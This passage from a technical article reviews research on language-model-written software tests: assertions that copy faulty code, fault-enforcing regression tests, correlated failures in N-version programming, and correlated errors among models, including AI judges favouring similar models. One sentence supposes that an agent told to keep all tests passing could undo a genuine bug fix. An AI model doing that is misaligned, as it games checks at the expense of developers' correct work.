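| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2 | 39.0 |
| Codestral | 80.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5 | 65.4 |

A later version of the paper added GPT-5 mini, which was by far the most accurate judge when the code was correct, but its accuracy also dropped the most when the code was faulty. Telling GPT-4o mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern. In one case, a model rejected a correct assertion on the grounds that the method should return −2, a value it had taken from the implementation.

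However, these percentages could also come from a general tendency to reject assertions when the code looks odd. With faulty code, the models also rejected more of the wrong assertions. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 81.1% of them when the code was correct and 96.1% when it was faulty, a rise of 15 points, while its rejections of correct assertions rose by 16 points. A sharper test would check whether the models accept wrong assertions that match the fault.

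The same experiment showed that models use other clues about the programmer's intention. When the researchers replaced descriptive names in developer-written tests with names such as `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o mini's acceptance of correct assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. A model can infer much about the expected behavior from a test name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, regardless of what the code does.

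### Generated tests in later versions of a project

A copied expected output does more damage if the test stays in the project. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) simulated this with 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They treated the resulting code as correct because all the changes had been merged.

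They then made small artificial changes to that code, for example by replacing one comparison with another. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model that saw both versions could write a test to detect it. Next, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them. It had six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran the final tests on the faulty and the correct code. The figures are percentages of tests:

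| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Passes on both | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Fails on both | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

Charoosaei and colleagues call a test fault-enforcing if it passes only on the faulty code. Depending on the library, these tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

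The procedure causes part of this imbalance. The model had to keep revising its test until it passed on the faulty code, so a test that correctly failed would normally have been revised or discarded. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns, which the existing tools they imitated would discard. The results therefore fairly represent a common workflow, but they exaggerate how readily a model would copy a fault if it could report a failure instead. The artificial faults are also simpler than many real ones.

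The researchers followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a fault-enforcing test through up to 49 later pull requests, reinserting the fault into each new version. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the affected lines. This is not very surprising, since nobody in the simulation was looking for the faults and a test's result rarely changes while the code it checks stays the same.

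At least one of the project's own tests exposed the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In the other cases, no developer-written test contradicted the generated one. The researchers also created deliberately harsh conditions by putting up to 24 faults into the same codebase, but the extra faults almost never made a fault-enforcing test fail.

When a developer fixes such a fault, the generated test fails, perhaps years after anyone last thought about its expected output. An automated agent told to keep all tests passing could undo the fix.

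### When it helps to show the code

Seeing the code can help a model write tests. A test has to call the program correctly, which is easy for a single Python function whose header is in the prompt. Testing a Java class may require creating several objects and calling their methods, and the code shows how. The code also shows which special cases the program handles, so a model can choose inputs that reach lines the existing tests have missed.

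Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, found that more code led to better assertions even when the code was faulty. They took 36 real Java bugs and a test that exposed each one, removed the assertions, and asked GPT-4o mini and StarCoder to write new ones. An answer counted as accurate if the completed test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code:

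| The model saw | Compiled | Accurate | Accurate, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 49.4 | 40.7 | about 83 |
| Test and faulty method | 59.2 | 40.4 | about 68 |
| Test and whole faulty class | 76.3 | 53.6 | about 70 |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, suggests that the gain came from more tests compiling, rather than from better expected outputs. The comparison is rough because the tests that compile without context may be the easy ones. The effect also depended on the model. Including the whole class in a plain prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 22.2% to 73.3% but lowered StarCoder's from 66.7% to 55.3%. With chain-of-thought prompts, which were given only to GPT-4o mini, accuracy was just 31.1%, and fewer than half of the resulting tests compiled.

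This is consistent with the finding that tests written from a description are better. Bodicoat and colleagues did not give the models a separate description, so a model that couldn't see the code had to guess from an unfinished test. A class can also include statements of what its code is meant to do. In one of their examples, the faulty method copies an object but leaves the copy connected to the original, so a change to one affects the other. The comment above the method describes the result as a "deep copy", meaning an independent one. A model that relies on the comment can write the right assertion even when it sees the faulty code.

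If the code is correct, copying its behaviour does no harm. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models descriptions from three collections of Python problems, with or without a program. On average, 72.4% of the tests were correct with the description alone, 73.9% with a correct program added, and 47.1% with an incorrect one. Showing the program thus gained 1.5 points if it was right and cost 25.3 points if it was wrong. If *q* is the share of correct programs, the gain outweighs the cost only when

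1.5*q* > 25.3(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 94%. The exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the models are old and the sample includes only problems that at least one of them got wrong. But new code from a model will often fall short of it, while a mature library that people have used for years may well exceed it.

Huang and colleagues also ran the tests on a separate set of faulty programs for the same problems, which resembles testing a later change that breaks working code. Tests written with a correct program in view detected 47.4% of these faults, compared with 40.6% for tests written from the description alone. Showing the code is therefore a sensible way to protect reliable software against future mistakes. But generating tests this way for new, unchecked code would "bake in" any errors, as Huang and colleagues put it.

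The code is also useful right after a repair. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model received a description of a known bug and the changes that fixed it, and its tests caught the bug in 20 of 29 cases, compared with five for the projects' existing tests. The comparison favours the model because it knew what to look for, but a developer who has just fixed a bug has the same information and needs this kind of test.

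For new code, it may be possible to keep most of the benefits without showing the faulty part. Zhao and colleagues left out the body of the method under test but kept its header, the class's constructors and the other methods. On correct code, compilation failures, false alarms and coverage stayed about the same as with the full code. The triggering rates found by Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that the task could also be split between two model calls, one to choose the inputs from the code and another to work out the expected outputs from the description alone.

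## Shared errors in code and tests written separately

Hiding a program from the test writer prevents them from copying its faults, but they still work from the same description as the programmer. If many readers would get a point in that description wrong, the program and the test can independently contain the same error. Engineers studied this problem decades before language models, in systems that run several versions of a program side by side.

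### N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification without discussing it. The system runs all the versions on every input and returns the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some engineers also hoped to save on testing by comparing the outputs of two versions, as with Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, instead of working out the correct ones.

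Both ideas depend on failures being independent, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that analysed simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students received 15 inputs with expected outputs for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure on an input if any of the program's 241 results differed from those of a reference solution.

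The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. This was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the independence hypothesis. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs, although the two would probably never have failed together by chance.

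About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, so ambiguity does not explain these shared faults. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. In another shared fault, the programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line.

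The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students dismissed the programs as casual classroom work with too little testing. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, many of the faults that caused coincident failures had looked unrelated.

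They also reported that a NASA-led group had confirmed their finding with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group and co-authored the published study with Knight and others, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The confirmation makes it hard to blame the original result on one set of students, although students wrote the programs in all of these experiments.

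Extra versions still reduced failures. On average, a group of three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, far fewer than a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, so the actual rate was roughly 35 times as high.

Testing may not find the shared faults either. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Their explanation is that people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers.

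### Why separate work can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can be correlated even if the teams work completely independently. They imagine drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. Let *d*(*x*) be the share of these programs that fail on input *x*, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. Two programs drawn independently both fail on that particular input with probability *d*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

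P(both fail) = E[*d*(*X*)²] = (E[*d*(*X*)])² + Var(*d*(*X*)).

The first term is the squared mean failure rate, which is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are difficult, each causing half of all programs to fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The mean failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance in failure rate across inputs. If one program fails on an input, that input must be difficult, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing on it too, rather than 5%.

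Separate calls to a language model with the same prompt produce something close to a random sample of programs, which human teams never quite do. The calls share no context and the model samples each answer afresh, but the programs will still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The prompts for a program and a test differ slightly but contain the same task description, so many of the difficult points will probably be the same too.

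*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the stronger claim that when the models that write and review code belong to the same family, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single model misses it. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this happens only in the extreme case where every input makes either all programs fail or none. The joint failure rate in the example would then be 5% instead of 2.5%. A language model would come close to this extreme if it misread a certain sentence in every call, but not if it misread it in only half of them.

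Correlation can be lower if the two programs come from different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty function. For methods A and B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[*d*_A(*X*)] · E[*d*_B(*X*)] + Cov(*d*_A(*X*), *d*_B(*X*)).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if what is difficult for one tends to be easy for the other. Suppose that A and B each have the failure pattern from the example, but not necessarily on the same 10% of inputs:

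| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Both fail | Covariance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.25% | 1.0 |
| One tenth | 0.25% | 0 |
| None | 0% | −0.25 |

A negative covariance would make a pair of programs more reliable than independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review, says this is possible in theory but that nobody could at that time justify assuming it for a real system. The review also warns that a different method is not always better. If B failed on a random 60% of inputs, its covariance with A would be zero, but the two would fail together on 3% of inputs, more often than two programs from A.

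The same reasoning applies when testing is one of the methods. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used a closely related model in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* to study several fault-finding techniques together. Adding a technique helps most if it finds faults the others tend to miss.

### When two failures become a false pass

Two programs that fail on the same input don't always produce the same output. Eckhardt and Lee counted a system failure whether or not the outputs matched, because they had in mind critical software with no safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson did the same. When a critic objected that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors, Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has also failed, which is reasonable for software that controls an aircraft.

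With tests, however, the critic's distinction matters a great deal. If the program's output and the expected output are wrong in different ways, the test fails and a developer has a reason to look. If *s* is the share of joint failures in which the two values match,

P(false pass) = P(both wrong) · *s*.

Suppose a program and a test writer follow the pattern with a joint failure rate of 2.5%, and *s* is 0.6. The tests then pass a wrong output on 1.5% of inputs. The program is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the tests miss 30% of its wrong outputs. With independent failures and the same *s*, they would miss only 3%.

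The value of *s* depends on the task. A function that returns true or false, such as the bank-balance function `below_zero`, has only one wrong answer for each input, so *s* is 1 unless the program crashes. For a function that returns a number or a list, *s* will be lower for miscalculations, which often give different values, but still close to 1 for shared misreadings.

### Do language models choose the same wrong answers?

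Multiple-choice questions make it easy to count matching errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong, which is *s* for a multiple-choice question.

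On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Models from different companies were only somewhat less alike. Typical Hugging Face models with different makers and architectures had an agreement rate of about 40%, three times the random rate. A shared maker added 6.6 percentage points to the rate, and a shared architecture added 7.6.

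More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. On Helm, the regression gives an agreement rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question will seem to share an error. Such questions would make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

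Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity over all questions, and not only those that both models get wrong. A simple agreement rate would be misleading here, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each answers according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is the same chance for two equally accurate models whose errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options and an accuracy of 80%, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so *c*_exp is about 65.3%. If the real models agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means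 the models agree no more than expected, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. CAPA treats different wrong answers as disagreement, so it is more relevant to false passes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key, so each judge had to supply the right answer itself, much as a model does when it writes a test's expected output. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67%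 of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Accepting such an answer is a false pass in the sense used here.

Goel and colleagues report that errors became more similar as models improved. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

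These figures probably overstate *s* for most code. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, often including one written to be tempting, whereas a function can usually return many wrong values. A closer measure is θ₀ from the B4 study, the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. It is low on most HumanEval problems but not all, as one would expect if most errors were slips and a few problems led to shared misreadings. But θ₀ is not the same as *s*, because a wrong program may still be right on the tested input. A figure for one model also cannot show whether tests from a different model would be safer.

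### What a second model adds

CodeT's experiments include a comparison across models. Chen and colleagues took the programs of four weaker models and selected among them using tests from code-davinci-002. The table compares this with selection using each model's own tests, in percent of problems solved:

| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval, own tests | HumanEval, code-davinci-002's tests | MBPP, own tests | MBPP, code-davinci-002's tests |
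|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| code-davinci-001 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
| InCoder | 20.6 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 50.3 |
| CodeGen | 36.7 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 60.0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the increase in every score to better tests, and code-davinci-002 did write more accurate expected outputs than InCoder and CodeGen. But its tests may also have helped because they contained fewer of the misreadings in the other models' programs.

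The table can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same pattern. InCoder and CodeGen gained the most, and they wrote the least accurate tests. They are also the only two models not from OpenAI, so their errors may have differed most from those of code-davinci-002. The two Codex models gained little, but they already wrote fairly good tests and were closely related to code-davinci-002. A more useful comparison would pair each model with an unrelated test writer whose tests were no more accurate than the model's own.

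Experiments that hide the code from the model also leave it unclear how often shared misreadings cause tests to miss faults. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the description alone missed some faults. Shared misreadings may explain some of these misses, but so may weak inputs and miscalculated expected outputs.

A second model is still worth trying for a developer who wants tests written separately from the code, especially if it is at least as accurate as the first. The leaderboard results suggest that choosing a model from a different company with a different architecture will remove some shared errors but leave many. A much weaker second model is a poor choice even if its errors are very different, because its wrong expected outputs would cause many false alarms.

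### An experiment to separate quality from independence

A crossed experiment with two models could distinguish better tests from more independent ones. Models A and B would each write programs for the same tasks. Then, in separate calls and without seeing any programs, both would give expected outputs for the same fixed list of inputs, so neither could gain an advantage by choosing better inputs. A reference solution would show which program outputs were wrong, and the researchers would count how many of those wrong outputs each model's tests accepted. The results might look like this, in invented percentages:

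| | Wrong outputs from A's programs | Wrong outputs from B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| A's tests accept | 20 | 12 |
| B's tests accept | 10 | 16 |

Tests accept an average of 18% of wrong outputs from their own model and 11% from the other one. B's tests accept fewer of A's wrong outputs than A's tests do, but more of B's, so B's tests are not simply better. The seven-point gap cannot come from an overall difference in test quality or in how easy the two models' faults are to find, because each model's tests and wrong outputs count equally in both averages.

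CodeT's table covers only part of such a design. It shows the weaker models' programs run against the stronger model's tests, but not the reverse. A full experiment should also report how often the tests reject correct outputs, as *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) does for its test-writing methods. Otherwise, a model that produced random expected outputs would seem to be a good independent source of tests.

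Repeating each call many times would also let researchers estimate the difficulty functions directly. The review of software diversity considered this impractical for a new project because it would require many independently written programs. Language models have made those programs easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Failures are also much more common in generated code than in safety-critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability safety-critical systems require. With a few hundred programs and expected outputs per task, researchers could calculate Littlewood and Miller's covariance for any two models and check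 how often their wrong values match.

The researchers could then rewrite the ambiguous descriptions and repeat the experiment. If the shared errors largely disappeared for both pairings, the wording was the main cause, and a clearer specification would help more than a second model. If the errors remained but occurred mostly when a model tested its own programs, having a different model write the tests would help more.

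## Checks that need no expected output

A misreading usually gets into a test through the expected output. Some tests have no expected output and check something weaker, such as whether the program finishes, whether its output has the right form, or whether two runs agree. This removes the risk of miscalculating the answer. The source of the weaker requirement determines whether the check can also expose a shared misreading.

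### Crashes, type errors and timeouts

A tester can watch for crashes without knowing anything about the task, but for the same reason a crash rarely exposes a misreading of it. For example, `sort_by_ends` and `sort_by_total` both finish normally on every list of non-negative integers.

Looking for crashes can even favour a program based on a misreading of the task. For example, the task may be to add the first and last elements of a list, but a program could instead add up the whole list. In Python, asking for the first element of an empty list raises an `IndexError`, while `sum` returns 0 for an empty list. If the model writes no special case for empty lists, only the program with the correct reading will crash.

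A type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data without running the program, has similar limits. It compares the code with type labels that the programmer or model wrote, so it can't distinguish the two versions of `sort_array`, which both take a list of integers and return another. A timeout needs a time limit, but a program that is still running after ten seconds may be stuck in a loop or merely slow. Programming contests publish their time limits, which gives the tester a little information that the model did not supply, but for most other functions somebody has to guess the limit.

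Crashes are also a small share of the faults that testers want to find. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had a language-model agent test ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. Of the 180 bugs they reported to the programs' maintainers, 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results. The share of crashes was low partly because the agent's tests did not look for them. In a separate 12-hour comparison, MetaMut, a tool designed to crash compilers, found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, and the agent's tests found four different ones.

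### Properties

A property is a statement that must be true of the output for every valid input. Write *V*(*x*) for "*x* is a valid input" and *R* for the property. A program *P* has the property if, for every *x*,

*V*(*x*) ⇒ *R*(*x*, *P*(*x*)).

A property-based test consists of a generator, which produces valid inputs, and a check of *R*. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

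For `sort_array`, an obvious property is that the output contains the same elements as the input, in ascending or descending order:

```python
def check_sorted(array):
    result = sort_array(array)
    ascending = sorted(array)
    assert result in (ascending, ascending[::-1])
```

A test can check a sorting program without an expected output by confirming that the result is in order and contains the same elements as the input, including duplicates. This catches a program that removes duplicates by converting the list to a set, and one that returns the result of `array.sort()`, which in Python is always `None`. The check on the elements is necessary because, as Naziri and colleagues point out, a sorting program that loses some of them can still produce an ordered list.

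However, `sort_by_total` passes this check on every input, and so does LLaDA's program with the swapped sort orders. A stricter property would require descending order when the sum of the first and last elements is even, and ascending order otherwise. Together with the first property, this determines the output completely, so it is an expected output in another form. A model that misread the docstring would write the stricter property using the sum of the whole list.

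He, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in their work on *PGS*, a system that repairs generated programs. They argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so properties break a "cycle of self-deception" in which tests have the same biases as the code. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct programs for 63%, and its verification accuracy was 87%. On the hard problems, the figures were 32.4% and 76.5%.

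The ease of checking properties is a good reason to expect fewer slips in them than in programs, but it's less convincing for misreadings, since a wrong requirement can also be easy to check. One example of a property given for PGS is that a sorting function's output must never decrease. That property would reject a correct `sort_array` program whenever the order should be descending. PGS would probably discard it, because the system removes any property that contradicts the example tests in the problem statement. This filter raised verification accuracy to 93%, but it relied on extra information from the examples.

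Properties may be more useful for explaining a fault already known to be real. He et al. took programs that had failed a public test and described the failure to the model either as a wrong output or as a violated property. Repair raised the success rate on the hard LiveCodeBench problems from 28.1% to 32.0% when the model was given the wrong output, and to 36.2% when it was given the violated property.

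### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation connects the outputs of two or more runs. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate this with a program for the sine function. Few people know the exact value of sin(12), but every *x* satisfies

sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*).

A tester can therefore run the program on 12 (the source test case) and then on π − 12 (the follow-up test case). If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty. It may still be wrong if they match, because a program that always returned 0 would pass, as would one that returned twice the sine.

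Although the identity comes from mathematics, a test based on it can still repeat a misreading of the task. Suppose the task means radians, the unit in which π is half a turn, but the program treats its input as degrees. It returns about 0.208 for 12 and −0.154 for π − 12, so testing sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) exposes the error. But a model that interpreted the task as using degrees would more naturally write the relation as sin(180 − *x*) = sin(*x*), which the faulty program passes and the correct one fails.

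A relation for `sort_array` can separate the two readings of its docstring. If only the first and last elements determine the sort order, changing the elements between them can never change the direction. To make sure the direction is always visible, the test should use lists whose first and last elements differ. Take [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6] as the source test case and replace the 3 with a 4:

- `sort_by_ends` computes 2 + 6 = 8 both times and returns a descending list both times.
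- `sort_by_total` computes 21 and then 22, so it returns an ascending list and then a descending one.

The second program violates the relation, and the tester did not need to know the correct order for either list. Replacing the middle elements at random changes the parity of their sum about half the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly reveal the difference.

A model that believes the whole list matters is unlikely to propose this relation. It might instead propose that adding 1 to any single element always reverses the order, which is true under the whole-list reading. The table shows whether four programs pass each check on all suitable lists:

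| Check | Correct program | Sums the whole list | Swaps the two orders | Drops duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes without a crash | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the same elements in ascending or descending order | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Changing the middle never changes the direction | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Adding 1 to any element reverses the direction | fail | pass | fail | fail |

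The last check rejects every program except the one with the misreading. No check in the table catches the swapped orders while accepting the correct program, because both programs change direction on the same inputs. To catch the swap, a test has to specify the right direction for at least one list.

If a model misreads the docstring in some calls but not others, it may write both of the last two relations. No program can satisfy both, so the conflict would reveal the model's uncertainty about the task, but not which relation to keep.

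Even carefully chosen relations can depend on how someone interprets the task. Segura and colleagues give the example of a shortest-path program, where swapping the start and the destination should leave the length unchanged. This holds if every road runs both ways, but a correct program can fail the test if some streets are one-way. Their procedure therefore allows preconditions that limit the inputs each relation applies to, and the tester has to get those right too.

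Valid relations are easier to find in optimization, the search for the best solution under stated constraints. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), the mathematics of optimization provides an unlimited number of provably valid relations, while testers in other fields usually guess them, mine them from existing material or collect them from many people. Proving a relation still requires a statement of what the optimization model is supposed to represent. Language models save much of the work of finding relations, but someone still has to check the relations they write. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that these can sound plausible but be logically invalid.

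### What model-written properties find

Naziri and colleagues studied Agentic-PBT, an agent that reads the documentation and code for one feature of a program and writes property-based tests for it. The agent then runs the tests and revises any whose failure it judges to be a false alarm. When the agent used Claude Opus 5, 54% of its tests mainly checked a condition on a single outcome, 21% used metamorphic relations, and 19% compared the output with another implementation. The property was stated in the documentation for 78% of the tests and in code for 14%.

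Most of the failures were false alarms. Two of the researchers examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures and judged nine (30%) to be real faults. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Proptest-AI, a simpler method that does not run or revise its tests, produced 1,298 distinct failures, and four of the 30 examined were real.

The bug reports were much more reliable. Another language-model agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every candidate they reported. Of the 180 reports, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and 68 were still undecided. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. The low rejection rate reflects both the agent's filtering and the human reading, so a developer looking at the raw failures should expect many more false alarms.

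In one case, the agent tested cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. The manual allows `*/2` in the day-of-week field, which means every second day starting from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared the model's schedule with cronie's. For one window that started on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday, when the job should not run.

People wrote all ten programs, including cronie, and a model wrote the tests, so there was no particular reason for the programmers and the model to misread a manual in the same way. The programs also had detailed documentation. The results are good evidence that models can find real faults by checking properties, but they do not show how well a model would check its own code.

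An earlier evaluation of the same agent had a similar limitation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran it on Python packages and judged 56% of the bug reports they reviewed to be valid. Of the 21 reports a scoring system ranked highest, 86% were valid. These percentages are higher than the 30% in the newer study because they cover only failures the agent still considered bugs after reviewing them.

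*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary example-based tests for model-written code. Each kind found 68.75% of the bugs, and together they found 81.25%, so each found 12.5% that the other missed. These percentages are exactly 11 and 13 out of 16, so the sample may have been very small.

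There is less evidence about model-written metamorphic relations. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for a parser of YAML, a text format for configuration files. The relation looked valid but raised a false alarm, because it does not always hold for one kind of multi-line YAML text. The researchers explained the cause to ChatGPT, gave it a failing input and asked it to correct the test. The new version mostly handled inputs like the example but still raised false alarms on others.

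Relations also cause false alarms when the program under test is a language model. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers checked 967 violations by hand, and 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a problem with the changed input. Text is harder to transform safely than a list of numbers, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary code may be quite different.

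### Comparing programs on the same inputs

Differential testing runs several programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so each program serves as a pseudo-oracle for the others. According to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), the method works very well for compilers and databases. Different groups have often implemented the same compiler or database standard, whereas programs from one language model are less independent. Comparing those programs can reveal a misreading of the task only if at least one of them is based on a different reading. The same limit applies to the clustering methods used to select programs.

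A difference in output doesn't show which program is correct. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a tool called TrickCatcher that generates variants of a program and runs them all on the same inputs. If some variants disagree with the original, the tool takes the most common output among the disagreeing variants as the expected output. This makes sense if the original is probably faulty. But if `sort_by_ends` is the original and a few variants sum the whole list, their output could become the expected one, even if most variants agree with the original.

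Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ALGO*, made the second program different on purpose. They asked ChatGPT Code Interpreter, an early version of ChatGPT that could run Python, for a slow but simple program that tries every possible solution. Such a program is called brute force, and it can serve as a reference for a faster one. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each kind of program was correct, ignoring time limits:

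| Program requested | LeetCode | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 88.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Efficient | 41.2 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

Asking for brute force helped a great deal on contest problems, where the difficulty lies in finding a fast algorithm. It didn't help on HumanEval, whose problems rarely need one. Most of the remaining mistakes on HumanEval must have other causes, such as misreading the description.

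ALGO compares the outputs of a slow brute-force program and a fast program on random inputs. The inputs have at most ten elements because brute force would take too long on larger ones. When the system chose one of 20 ChatGPT programs for each CodeContests problem, 4.4% of the choices were correct with the tests in the problem statement, 6.8% with tests that ChatGPT wrote directly, and 12.0% with ALGO's tests. Since the same model wrote the programs in all three cases, most of the improvement probably came from better expected outputs.

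One LeetCode problem shows what the second algorithm can and can't correct. The problem asks for the shortest time in which several mechanics working at once can repair all the cars, where a mechanic of rank *r* needs *r* · *n*² minutes to repair *n* cars. With ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 and ten cars, the answer is 16 minutes, and the mechanics repair 2, 2, 2 and 4 cars respectively. The reference program tries every way of dividing the cars. It exposed a faulty program that divided them by a quick rule, and its answers matched those of a correct program that searched over possible times.

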